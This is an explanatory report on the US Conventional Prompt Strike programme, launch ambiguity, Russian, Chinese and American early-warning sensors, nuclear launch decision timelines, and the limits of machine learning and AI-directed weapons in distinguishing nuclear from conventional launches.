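# Conventional Prompt Strike, Launch Ambiguity and the Verification of AI-Directed Weapons

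## Conventional Prompt Strike and the question a launch raises

Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS) is a United States military programme for missiles that can hit a distant target quickly with a non-nuclear warhead. The Pentagon called it Prompt Global Strike in the 2000s, and the Navy now also uses the newer name for one particular missile. During the Cold War, the missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour carried nuclear warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union built satellites, radars and command centres to detect them, so that leaders could choose to retaliate before they landed. A conventional missile of the same kind looks the same on those sensors. Whoever detects it has a few minutes to judge what it carries, where it will land and what the attacker wants to destroy. Specialists call this problem launch ambiguity. The programme has always faced it, and better engineering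 alone cannot remove it. A newer version of the problem concerns weapons that use software to help choose the target or the moment of release.

### Missiles, gliders and early warning

A ballistic missile's rocket motors burn for a few minutes and drop away, and the warhead then coasts through space under gravity until it falls on its target. The path that reaches a given range with the least speed is called the minimum-energy trajectory. For a range of 10,000 km, it peaks about 1,300 km above the Earth. Planners can also choose a lower path, called a depressed trajectory, which shortens the flight but needs more speed to cover the same range. On either path, once a radar has measured the coasting warhead's position and velocity accurately enough, a computer can work out where it will land.

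A boost-glide weapon launches like a ballistic missile but takes a different path to its target. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the sequence in *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026). A missile carries the payload to the edge of space, a glide body separates from it, and the glide body uses aerodynamic lift to extend its range and steer toward the target. Press reports usually call such weapons hypersonic, meaning that they fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but an intercontinental ballistic warhead flies much faster than that. The steering matters more to an opponent, because the simple calculation that predicts where a falling warhead will land is not reliable for a weapon that can steer.

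In an early-warning system, satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile's rocket motors soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile later, once it climbs above their horizon, and command centres combine the data to predict where it is going. Pavel Podvig noted in *Russia and the Prompt Global Strike Plan* (2006) that Russia was then the only country besides the United States with a system able to detect ballistic missile launches. The debate over conventional missiles therefore focused on Russia at first.

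Both countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes of an order because some of those missiles are vulnerable on the ground. Each side bases part of its force in silos whose locations the other has long known, and an accurate attack could destroy many of the missiles in them. A government that fears this can absorb the attack and reply with whatever survives, mainly submarines at sea, or it can launch the silo missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. The second option, known as launch on warning, requires ready missiles and crews on duty round the clock.

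Podvig put the flight time of a long-range ballistic missile at thirty minutes or less to almost any target. Satellites need part of that time to detect the launch, radars to confirm it, officers to brief the leader, and crews to receive and carry out an order, so something like ten minutes may remain for the decision itself. A missile from a submarine close to the coast leaves less. Neither government has to use the option, but because it exists, a detected launch sets a deadline for deciding whether to use it. Podvig found it ironic that the short flight time that makes ballistic missiles attractive for a prompt conventional strike also leaves the other side so little time to work out what is happening.

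### The conventional Trident plan and its successors

*Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, traces American interest in fast conventional missiles to changes after the Cold War. The United States had kept bases in Europe and Asia, close to where it expected to fight, but planners could no longer assume that the next war would begin near a base. They also expected opponents to hide, bury or move important targets, so a target might be visible only briefly. In 2003 the Department of Defense used the name "prompt global strike" for a non-nuclear weapon that could reach any point on the globe in about an hour, even where the United States had no forces nearby. The Congressional Research Service described this as a "niche" capability, with a small number of weapons for a few select, critical targets.

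The quickest way to get such a weapon was to change the warhead on one the Navy already had. The Trident II is the ballistic missile that American submarines carry for nuclear war, and in 2006 the Pentagon's strategy review called for a conventional version within two to four years. This plan became known as the Conventional Trident Modification. As Podvig described it, US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, wanted two conventional missiles alongside 22 nuclear ones on each of twelve submarines, for a total of 24 conventional and 264 nuclear missiles. All would be from the same family and launched from the same kind of submarine. The Bush administration asked for $127 million for the 2007 fiscal year and hoped to have a first capability by 2011. Congress refused most of the request and granted $5 million to study the concept further. It rejected funding for the plan again in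 2008, the year a National Research Council committee published its own assessment of the risks.

Russia had objected publicly before Congress voted. In his May 2006 address to parliament, President Vladimir Putin warned that launching such a missile could provoke "an inadequate reaction by nuclear powers, including full-scale retaliation strikes". The Russian word translated literally as "inadequate" means out of proportion. The chief of the Russian General Staff and the defence minister later repeated the warning. General James Cartwright, then head of Strategic Command, played it down and suggested that the Russians were not talking about what Russia itself would do.

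Podvig partly agreed with Cartwright. He wrote that it was virtually impossible to imagine Russian leaders deliberately ordering full-scale retaliation because their sensors had detected one missile. He worried instead about an accident. Command systems react to many events in ways that their designers fixed in advance, and no outsider can know how a Russian system would handle a launch that fits none of the expected patterns. One automatic step might set off the next until leaders found themselves close to a decision that nobody had meant to reach. He thought the probability very low, but he also thought that conventional missiles would raise it, perhaps substantially, because no country had yet fired an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile in combat, and this plan would make such firings an ordinary option. Cartwright's answer addresses the risk that a rational leader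 misreads a launch, but does little to address the risk that a chain of procedures gets ahead of the leader.

After the Trident plan stalled, the programme moved toward gliders. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to develop one that would ride on a modified Peacekeeper, a land-based intercontinental missile, but gave up after test failures. Work on a different glider continued. In 2012 the Pentagon changed the programme's focus from "prompt global strike" to "prompt strike". Without the demand for global reach, planners could consider putting the glider on a sea-based intermediate-range missile. Such a missile has to be launched much closer to its target, from a ship, a submarine or an ally's territory. Unlike the conventional Trident, it does not have to use the same body as a nuclear missile.

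### The programme in late 2026

The Navy and the Army are buying the same missile, which the Navy calls Conventional Prompt Strike and the Army calls the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, or Dark Eagle. According to GAO, the two versions share a missile and glide body and differ mainly in how they launch. The Army's missile ignites in its launcher, which is mounted on a trailer. Compressed gas pushes the Navy's missile out of its canister, and the motor fires once the missile is a safe distance above the ship or submarine.

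The Navy plans to put the missile first on its three Zumwalt-class destroyers, large stealthy ships that lost their original purpose when the Navy cut the class from 32 ships to three because of cost, and then on Virginia-class submarines in the early 2030s. In July 2026 GAO found that work on the destroyers was 24 months behind schedule. The Navy now expects to begin test flights from the class in 2027 instead of 2025. Production is well below the goal of twelve missiles a year. In 2020 the Navy estimated that the programme would cost $31 billion over its life and deliver 262 missiles; by 2024 the estimate was $41 billion for 224. The Army plans to spend more than $10 billion on another 48 missiles and their ground equipment.

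GAO puts the price of a CPS missile at nearly $50 million, so nobody will fire these weapons in large numbers. Cheaper designs may change that. Xiaodon Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles for the Navy through fiscal 2031, at a total of $10.1 billion, or a little over $2 million each. If Congress pays for them, Russian and Chinese officers will have far more conventional launches to interpret than the two dozen Tridents of 2006 could have produced.

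Dark Eagle is further along than the Navy's version, despite a poor start. The Army planned to field the first battery in 2023. But the booster failed in a test in October 2021, and a test of the whole missile failed in June 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon*. The missile first flew successfully with the Army's own launcher and operations centre in December 2024, according to *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. On 30 November 2026, Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who manages the Army's missile purchases, as saying, "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go." Two more batteries are to follow by fiscal 2028.

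"Fielded" means that a unit has its equipment, regardless of how well the missile works. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, the test office did not expect to have enough data to judge the weapon's combat effectiveness until early 2027. The office's report on the Army's operational assessment will be classified, so the public may never learn how effective the missile is.

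In late April 2026, during a ceasefire that had held since 9 April, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for Dark Eagle to use against Iran. Bloomberg first reported the request, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US seeks to deploy hypersonic missile for the first time against Iran*. The command argued that Iran had moved its mobile missile launchers out of range of the Army's Precision Strike Missile, which can hit targets more than 300 miles away. Bloomberg's source said the United States had no more than eight Dark Eagles. Eight would fill one battery, which has four launchers with two missiles each.

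The military case was thin. *Dark Eagle in the Desert* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, compared those eight missiles with Iran's stock of launchers. Israel had counted about 470 before the war, and press reports suggested that around half were still working and not trapped underground. Eight fewer launchers would not have changed the outcome. The institute thought the larger effect would be in Russia, since the missile could reach Moscow from a base in Jordan, approaching from a direction that Russian radars cover poorly.

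No approval or refusal of the request seems to have become public. In the weeks after the story broke, officials had not even confirmed that the request existed, as Fox News' *Iran MOCKS US war strategy as Trump weighs strikes* noted. The missile next appeared on Guam, where soldiers trained with it in June 2026 during the exercise Valiant Shield, Seth Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. He got no immediate reply when he asked whether it was still there. Fighting around Iran resumed in July with about two weeks of American strikes near the Strait of Hormuz, until the head of Central Command advised stopping because the designated targets were mostly exhausted, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). On 20 July Stars and Stripes (2026) wrote that the United States had not yet deployed a hypersonic missile operationally.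 On that evidence Dark Eagle had not gone to the Middle East by then, and it has probably still not been fired in combat.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

If Central Command had received its battery and used it, Russian officers could have been unsure of several things at once. Analysts name each kind of uncertainty separately because a measure that removes one can leave another in place.

**Warhead ambiguity** is uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The 2006 Trident plan is the clearest example. Each of twelve submarines would have carried two conventional missiles and 22 nuclear ones, and a satellite would have recorded the same kind of exhaust plume from either type. Podvig stated that early-warning satellites and radars cannot distinguish the two kinds of launch.

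**Destination ambiguity** is uncertainty about which country or place a missile in flight will hit. Suppose a Dark Eagle battery in Qatar fires at a launcher near Tehran, which Lozano has said the missile can reach, according to The War Zone. The glider heads almost due north. If it turned slightly west and flew about 1,800 km farther, it would reach Engels, a Russian strategic bomber base on the Volga that FPRI places within Dark Eagle's range from the Middle East. For the first part of the flight, the track fits either destination. Observers could identify a ballistic warhead's destination much sooner, because its path after burnout leads to only one place.

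**Target ambiguity** is uncertainty about whether an attack is aimed at nuclear or conventional forces. The Engels air base is again an example. Its bombers are part of Russia's nuclear force, but Russia has also used them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. If the United States struck the base during a war in Europe, it might do so only to end those raids, but leaders in Moscow could still read the strike as the first move against their nuclear arsenal. The doubt would remain even if they knew for certain that the warhead was conventional and exactly where it had landed.

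**Pre-launch ambiguity** is uncertainty about whether a deployed missile is nuclear-armed. Chinese analysts cannot tell from the Army's photographs of Dark Eagle on Guam what is inside the canisters. The United States describes the weapon as non-nuclear, and there is no public sign that this is untrue. But hypersonic missiles as a class can carry nuclear warheads, so a cautious planner in Beijing must decide whether to accept the American description or prepare for it to be false. That decision affects where China puts its forces and how ready it keeps them, even when there is no crisis.

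### The same doubt about software

These definitions apply to any weapon, not only a rocket, that a rival can see without knowing the most important fact about it. Software can hide such a fact as well as a nose cone can. An AI-directed weapon is one for which software trained on data chooses or recommends the target, route or moment of release. Two identical drones crossing a border look the same on the defender's screen, even if their targets are chosen differently. One might be flying to coordinates that an officer typed in an hour earlier, while the other searches for anything that resembles an air-defence radar and will attack when its program finds a match.

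The defender would want to know what the drone carries, as with a missile. It would also want to know whether a person approved the target and can still call off the attack, and whether the program will do what its owner expects when it meets something that was not in its training data. Missiles hardly raise these further questions. If the drone hits a nuclear command post, the defender may have little time to decide whether a government ordered the strike or a program made a mistake.

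Software is also harder to verify than a warhead. A nuclear warhead has mass and contains radioactive material, so an inspector who gets close enough can take measurements. A program leaves no comparable trace on the outside of a weapon, and its owner can replace it overnight without touching the airframe. Governments also have decades of experience with missile launches, test notifications and arms inspections, while much of the evidence on AI-directed weapons comes from proposals, wargames and surveys.

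## What early-warning sensors can and cannot tell

Early-warning crews get most of their practice from harmless launches. By 2008, governments had fired hundreds of long-range rockets for tests, training and space flight, according to the National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a study Congress ordered when it cut the conventional Trident budget. Crews learned from these launches what a harmless one looks like on their screens. They can usually determine where a ballistic missile came from and, after some minutes, where it will land. They could not determine what it carries even with more sensitive instruments.

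### From ignition to impact

A three-stage solid-fuel missile fired from a silo at a target 10,000 km away burns its motors for about three minutes, roughly a minute per stage. The exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, including a band near 2.7 micrometres. Water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs the same band, so the Earth looks dark in it from orbit and the plume stands out. The absorption also hides the plume at first, so a satellite usually detects it only after the missile has climbed above the clouds and most of the moisture, some tens of seconds into the flight.

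Gas flares, fires and sunlight on high cloud shine in the infrared, as rocket plumes do, so software compares successive images and keeps the spots that move as a climbing rocket would. The first Soviet satellites sent their images straight to the ground for this processing. Hendrickx concluded in *EKS*, from Russian contracts, patents and company papers, that Russia's current satellites, called Tundra, probably do much of it on board. Their telescope apparently has a wide-angle and a narrow-angle channel, so operators can search a large area and then examine part of it closely.

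By the end of the third minute, the crew has a record of the whole burn. The brightness dips each time one stage burns out and the next ignites. The timing of those dips, the total burn time and the brightness differ from one missile type to another; a large liquid-fuel missile may burn for five minutes. Analysts compare the record with profiles from earlier tests. The satellite can also locate the launch point well enough to place it in a known silo field or an empty stretch of ocean. Together, this information is often enough to identify the missile. The National Research Council's committee warned that sometimes it is not, and that an observer who cannot identify the missile cannot be sure of its maximum range.

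When the last stage stops, the plume vanishes and most infrared satellites lose the missile. The warhead then coasts through space for about 32 minutes, and the crew has to follow it by radar. A radar measures distance by timing the echoes of its pulses, bearing from the direction of the beam, and speed toward or away from the antenna from the change in the echo's frequency. A computer can work out the warhead's full position and velocity from a series of these measurements. But a radar cannot detect the warhead until it rises above the horizon, and a radar beside the target would not detect this warhead until about 11 minutes before impact. Radars near a country's borders can detect warheads earlier, so the Soviet Union put most of its radars there.

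Soviet planners settled on this combination of satellites and radars in 1972 (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Radars tracked trajectories more accurately than satellites. They also worked on different physical principles, so a fault in the infrared sensors was unlikely to appear on the radars as well.

### Predicting the impact point

A short formula links the range of a minimum-energy trajectory to the speed v that the missile needs when its motors stop:

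v² = gR · 2s / (1 + s), where s = sin(range / 2R)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The formula leaves out the air, the Earth's rotation and the height at which the motors stop, but it gives roughly the right speeds. For a range of 10,000 km, range / 2R is 0.785 radians, or about 45 degrees, so s is 0.707 and 2s / (1 + s) is 0.828. With R in metres, gR is 62.5 million, so v² is about 51.8 million and v is about 7.2 km per second.

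If the crew's estimate of the speed is 1% too high, an error of 72 metres per second, running the formula backwards gives a range of about 10,450 km. An estimate 1% too low gives about 9,580 km. A 1% error in speed therefore moves the predicted impact by more than 400 km, which in much of the world is enough to put it in a different country. Each metre per second of error moves the predicted impact by about 6 km, so to place it within 10 km, the crew must know the speed to better than 2 metres per second.

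Errors in direction matter less. A one-degree error in heading shifts the predicted impact point about 110 km to the side. A one-degree error in climb angle shifts it by less than 10 km, because a minimum-energy missile flies at the angle that gives the greatest range for its speed, and a small change from that angle reduces its range only slightly.

Satellites alone give a poor forecast of where a missile will land. A satellite measures the direction to the plume but not the distance, so a crew with only one satellite in view has to assume a climb profile to estimate the missile's speed. The speed also keeps changing until the motors stop. If the missile accelerates at five times gravity just before burnout, each extra second of burning adds about 50 metres per second and carries the warhead some 300 km farther. Ten seconds before burnout, even a perfect measurement would leave a strip of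 possible landing points about 3,000 km long, because only the attacker knows when the motor will stop. After burnout, only gravity shapes the path, and each new radar measurement narrows the forecast, partly because errors have less time to grow.

The National Research Council's committee concluded that other countries could not be certain of a boost-glide weapon's target until it had hit. But a glider has no motor and loses speed to the air throughout its flight, so the area it can reach keeps shrinking, and an observer who tracks it well can rule out countries as targets with growing confidence. The observer still learns much less than from tracking a ballistic missile, and learns it later.

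### Why the warhead stays hidden

Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, so in space a nuclear warhead, a conventional warhead and a block of concrete follow the same path if they have the same position, speed and direction at burnout. Even a perfect measurement of the trajectory would therefore not reveal which one the missile carried.

A missile's plume does not reveal whether its payload is nuclear, because the plume's brightness and colour depend on the propellant and the motor. An analyst could in principle estimate the payload's weight from the missile's acceleration. But a Trident II weighs about 59 tonnes at launch and can lift just under 3, so the payload is at most a twentieth of the total, and small variations in the motor would make the estimate imprecise. Even an exact weight would reveal little, because nuclear missiles of one type carry different numbers of warheads,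 and engineers can make a conventional payload as heavy as a nuclear one.

Radar echoes depend on an object's size, shape and surface, and a conventional warhead can travel inside the same kind of cone as a nuclear one. During the last minute or so, when the air begins to slow the warhead, its weight and shape affect its path, but two warheads of equal weight and shape fall the same way. The radiation from a warhead's nuclear material is far too weak to reach any of these sensors.

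So observers have to infer whether a missile is nuclear from the circumstances of its launch. A missile from a field of silos that hold only nuclear weapons is presumably nuclear. Under the 2006 Trident plan, the same submarines would have carried both nuclear and conventional missiles, so knowing which vessel had fired would not have helped. The launch location can also mislead. If a Trident had flown toward Russia or China from an ocean area where the United States did not normally test, the committee wrote, observers would have had little choice but to assume it was nuclear.

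The type of booster also matters, mainly because of its reputation. The committee noted that the B-52 bomber and several kinds of cruise missile once had purely nuclear roles, and that after years of conventional use nobody took their appearance as a sign of nuclear war. It expected the Trident's reputation to change in the same way. But a missile with no nuclear history could be given a nuclear warhead, and the committee saw no reason why other governments should believe an American statement that it had not been. It added that the United States had never put nuclear weapons on a new delivery system without first testing and exercising it in that role, which foreign intelligence might notice.

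The number of missiles is probably the most reassuring clue, because a handful cannot disarm Russia. Russian spokesmen later said that this was how they had recognised that a Norwegian research rocket, whose launch worried them in January 1995, was not an American attack. But the number shows only the scale of an attack, and a single nuclear warhead could be meant to blind the warning system before a larger strike. The clue also depends on conventional missiles staying scarce. With the cheaper hypersonic missiles that the Pentagon has requested, a conventional salvo could include dozens of missiles.

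A ballistic missile's path is the strongest clue to whether an observer is under attack. A warhead headed for Iran is not an attack on Russia, whatever it contains. In the committee's view, a country that detects nothing cannot overreact, and neither can one that tracks the missile well. The danger comes from partial detection, for example when a country's satellites detect a launch but its radars are too poor to predict the trajectory. On that reasoning, the danger depends heavily on which sensors each country has in working order.

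### Russia's satellites and radars

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko, entered limited service in 1978 and full combat duty in 1982. They could detect a burning missile against space but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore chose elongated orbits, rising to about 39,700 km, from which a satellite saw the American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disk. Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so continuous watch required at least four. The full constellation had nine.

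This geometry left out the oceans. According to Podvig, the planners accepted this because they judged that submarine missiles alone posed no serious threat to Soviet strategic forces. They wanted warning of an attack large enough to prevent retaliation and never required the system to detect isolated launches. Podvig concluded in 2002 that it could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect a single missile. A conventional strike would be a small launch, quite possibly from the sea, and the planners did not require the system to detect launches like that.

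The view along the rim also exposed the telescopes to the Sun. In September 1983 the system falsely reported an American missile attack. Podvig blamed software that could not handle reflected sunlight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and later received international awards for his decision. Hendrickx thinks senior commanders might well have cancelled the alarm anyway, because the ground radars showed nothing.

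Tundra satellites can detect a plume against the Earth, and Russia launched six of them between 2015 and 2022. Outsiders have to infer how many still work. An Oko satellite drifted off its station unless controllers corrected its orbit every 70 to 90 days, so when the corrections stopped, outsiders knew it had failed. Podvig applied this test to the Tundras in December 2025 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025). He found that one satellite had made its last correction in March and another in July, and estimated that perhaps one was still functioning, down from three in the spring.

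Four days later Podvig qualified the estimate in a correction on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026). Colleagues had objected that Tundra satellites look straight down and can tolerate more drift. Jonathan McDowell noticed that the four newest satellites still reached the tops of their orbits over nearly the same longitudes. Scott Tilley found that all four had begun to shift westward at about the same time, around September 2025, which looks more like one planned manoeuvre than four separate failures. Tilley also recorded normal radio activity. Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing and said he might have "jumped the gun", but he still thought a healthy satellite would make regular orbit corrections. He expected the matter to become clearer within months. On 3 December 2026, the site's *Blog archive* listed no later post about the satellites' condition.

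The number of working satellites is therefore somewhere between one and four. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, four would probably be enough for continuous coverage of all likely launch areas, but reliable detection would take a full constellation of about ten. Podvig does not find the shortage alarming. Russia had no warning satellites for a time after 2015, as he recalled on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), and it has always relied on them less than the United States does.

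Russia's early warning therefore depends mostly on its radars. Podvig's website lists operating early-warning radars at eleven sites in Russia and Belarus, but some of those entries are doubtful. In an update published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) on 19 August, he wrote that Ukrainian drones had struck the Armavir station in May 2024, apparently damaging both of its radars, and that outsiders did not know whether they were working again. He was also unsure about Olenegorsk in the far north-west, where the latest public image of a new radar dated from 2021. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked a few days after Armavir, but it was unclear whether the site was damaged.

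The Armavir radar in southern Russia faces the approaches from the Middle East, where Central Command wanted to put the conventional Dark Eagle missile. If the Army had fired it from there while Armavir was out of action, Russian satellites might have reported a launch with no radar in the right place to follow it. That is close to the dangerous case the committee described. Without any satellites, Russia would have less time to respond, but its first warning of a missile would include a track.

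### China's new system and the American one

In 2008 the National Research Council's committee saw no sign that any foreign country except Russia could detect a long-range missile launch. That is out of date, because China has since put infrared satellites into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) reported that China had probably added two of them in 2024 and early 2025. It said the satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. By then the three-stage missile in the example above would have just burned out, and its warhead would still have half an hour to fly.

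Large ground radars then probably confirm the alert and add data. The Pentagon thinks that China wants this system for its own form of launch on warning. Such a policy would require firing missiles in quick succession, as Chinese crews did with several intercontinental missiles from a training centre in December 2024. China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles. These are American estimates of a secret system, and the detection times in particular are unconfirmed. The satellites belong to a series that China describes as communications tests. *Informational reference regarding the launch of the TJSW-27A* (2026), a Ukrainian government notice, reports that two more went up on 30 July 2026 and that China does not disclose what individual satellites do.

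The change could raise or lower the risk that China mistakes a conventional strike for a nuclear attack. Satellites and radars let China detect an American missile in flight, so China could also misread one. China has a much smaller nuclear force than Russia, so the committee thought it might take even a small apparent attack more seriously. But good radar coverage would let Chinese officers see that a ballistic missile was heading elsewhere.

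The United States has the longest experience with early-warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit. It launched its first in 1970 under the Defense Support Program and began replacing them with the Space-Based Infrared System in 2011; the sixth of the newer geosynchronous satellites went up in 2022. The older satellites watched the oceans as well as Soviet missile fields. The Soviet Union could not copy the American system because a geosynchronous satellite with a full view of American territory would have been out of sight of Soviet ground stations, and Moscow had no relay stations on allied soil. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, describes the American satellites as a second generation, whereas China is still building its first. The geosynchronous part of the Russian system remains a plan. According to Hendrickx, its scanner would sweep the whole visible face of the Earth every 4.2 seconds.

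American radars face mainly north, toward the shortest routes from Russia and China, which leaves a gap to the south. The Soviet Union built an orbital weapon in the late 1960s to attack from the south, over Antarctica, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) describes Russia's new Sarmat missile, tested in May 2026, as a revival of that approach. If a missile took the southern route, American officers would depend more on satellites and have fewer radars to confirm the satellite data.

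Better satellites cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries. The Pentagon considers the DF-26, an accurate Chinese intermediate-range missile, well suited to a low-yield nuclear warhead, and China also has a conventional version. An American crew could detect a DF-26 seconds after ignition, identify it and predict its impact point to within a kilometre without knowing whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional.

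### Machine learning on the warning side

Chinese researchers hope that software can make warning both faster and more reliable. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, reviewed Chinese military and technical writing on this. They found several army-affiliated teams that use machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors and classify the object in view. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to sort real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. These are published studies, and it is not publicly known which of the methods, if any, China's command centres use.

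Filtering out false alarms is the most promising use of machine learning. Sunlight reflected at certain angles caused the 1983 alarm, and satellites record such reflections constantly, so a program would have plenty of examples to learn from. It would also need a very low error rate. A scanner that covers the Earth every 4.2 seconds makes about 7.5 million sweeps a year, so a program that raised a false alarm on one sweep in a million would do so seven or eight times a year.

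Recognising the missile type is harder. Tests and space launches supply some hundreds of examples, spread unevenly across types, and governments fly their newest missiles least. A program trained only on older types will match a new missile to the one it most resembles, unless its designers let it answer "unknown". People make this mistake too, as Ukrainian officials did when they first took Russia's Oreshnik for an intercontinental missile. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at an enemy, so no program can be trained on a real example of the event that is most important to recognise.

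More data would not reveal the warhead. Probability theory has a simple rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if nuclear) / P(evidence if conventional)

Two Tridents with different warheads produce the same plume and track, so a sensor is equally likely to record a given signal from either, and the signal doesn't change the odds that the warhead is nuclear. Any confidence a program reports about the warhead comes from its designers or its training data. A program that used the totals in the 2006 plan, 264 nuclear Tridents and 24 conventional ones, would report a 92% chance of a nuclear warhead for every Trident launch, even one aimed at a terrorist camp, although a president would be far more willing to fire a conventional one. A program trained on launches from before the plan, when every deployed Trident was nuclear,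 would report an even higher probability. The National Research Council's committee expected foreign officers to adjust after years of reading about the weapon, discussing it with Americans and watching exercises, but someone would have to make the same adjustment to the software by hand.

A classifier could use the circumstantial clues (the launch site, the number of missiles, and the state of relations between the two countries) and weigh them more consistently than a tired officer. But an attacker knows the same clues and can manipulate them, and the classifier would have almost no past cases from which to learn how much weight to give each one.

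Richter and Tom worry most about what happens when software merges the sensors. American practice requires two different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radars, to each confirm an attack before retaliation, a rule known as dual phenomenology. If each kind of sensor gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, and the faults were unrelated, both would give a false alarm at the same moment about once in 26,000 years. A program that blends the raw data and returns a single verdict can lose that protection, because an officer may no longer be able to tell whether the radar agreed or whether a strong satellite signal outweighed a blank radar screen. Officers under time pressure would also find it hard to reject a verdict that the program presented with confidence.

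The paper notes that fusing data does not prove that China lacks such a rule. It would count it as a good sign if Chinese designers kept a separate assessment for each type of sensor or treated the fused result only as advice, but it has so far found little evidence of either in Chinese journals. The evidence it does cite suggests an emphasis on speed. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack.

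A two-sensor rule protects against sensor faults, but even a strict one would not reduce launch ambiguity. Satellites would correctly detect a conventional missile's plume, and radars would correctly detect its warhead.

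## Deciding how to respond to a launch of unknown payload

Warning officers decide only whether an alarm is credible. Once satellites and radars confirm that a missile is real, the head of state must choose a response without knowing what it carries. The options are to wait for the missile to land, raise the readiness of the nuclear forces, or launch. Only launching is irreversible, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled.

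### How many minutes each choice allows

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, spent much of his career studying this procedure. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he estimated its timeline if Russia fired missiles at the United States. The timeline is an expert's reconstruction, not an official document.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume |
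| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
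| 18–22 | The Pentagon sends the order and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | Silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The warning teams have about three minutes for their first judgement; *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) gives three or four. The president has about seven minutes, though NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, puts the limit at twelve. On Blair's schedule, the radar data arrive while the president is deliberating, so the discussion may begin with satellite data alone.

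The president must decide by about minute 17 if the silo missiles are to launch before the first warheads land. A president who waits does not face that deadline. Blair expects American submarines to begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time some warheads will have landed.

Russian leaders have less time to decide than American leaders. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, found that in most scenarios satellites and radars would both have confirmed an attack on the United States 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until 20 minutes before impact, and a second kind of sensor might not confirm the attack until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Russia has less warning because American submarines can fire from close to its territory and its radars stand near the targets they protect. Blair allows about ten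 minutes between the U.S. president's decision and the last silo launch. If Russia needs as long, its leaders would have five to seven minutes to decide after confirmation in the better cases and none in the worst.

### Raising the alert instead

Soviet planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because of this shortage of time, and built a procedure around the middle choice. Podvig (2025) describes the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, the launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. When a validated alarm reached the General Staff, the duty officer would set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would use portable terminals called Cheget to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not give one.

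They would then have to wait for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch order could follow, according to notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Podvig published the notes in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019). The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation if it confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership.

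This rule would work well for a conventional missile. A conventional warhead causes no nuclear explosion, so doubt about the payload would end at impact. Even a conventional strike that cut off the leaders in Moscow would meet only one of the reserve post's conditions.

It is unclear whether Russia still follows the rule. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of air and space weapons against it. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia could launch on warning. But he thinks the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, and he sees no change in the geography that shaped the Soviet procedure.

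In August 2020, two officers of Russia's General Staff wrote in the military's newspaper that any attacking missile "will be perceived as carrying a nuclear warhead", according to the Air Force Times' *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020). They left the response open, saying that the leadership would determine its scope as the situation developed.

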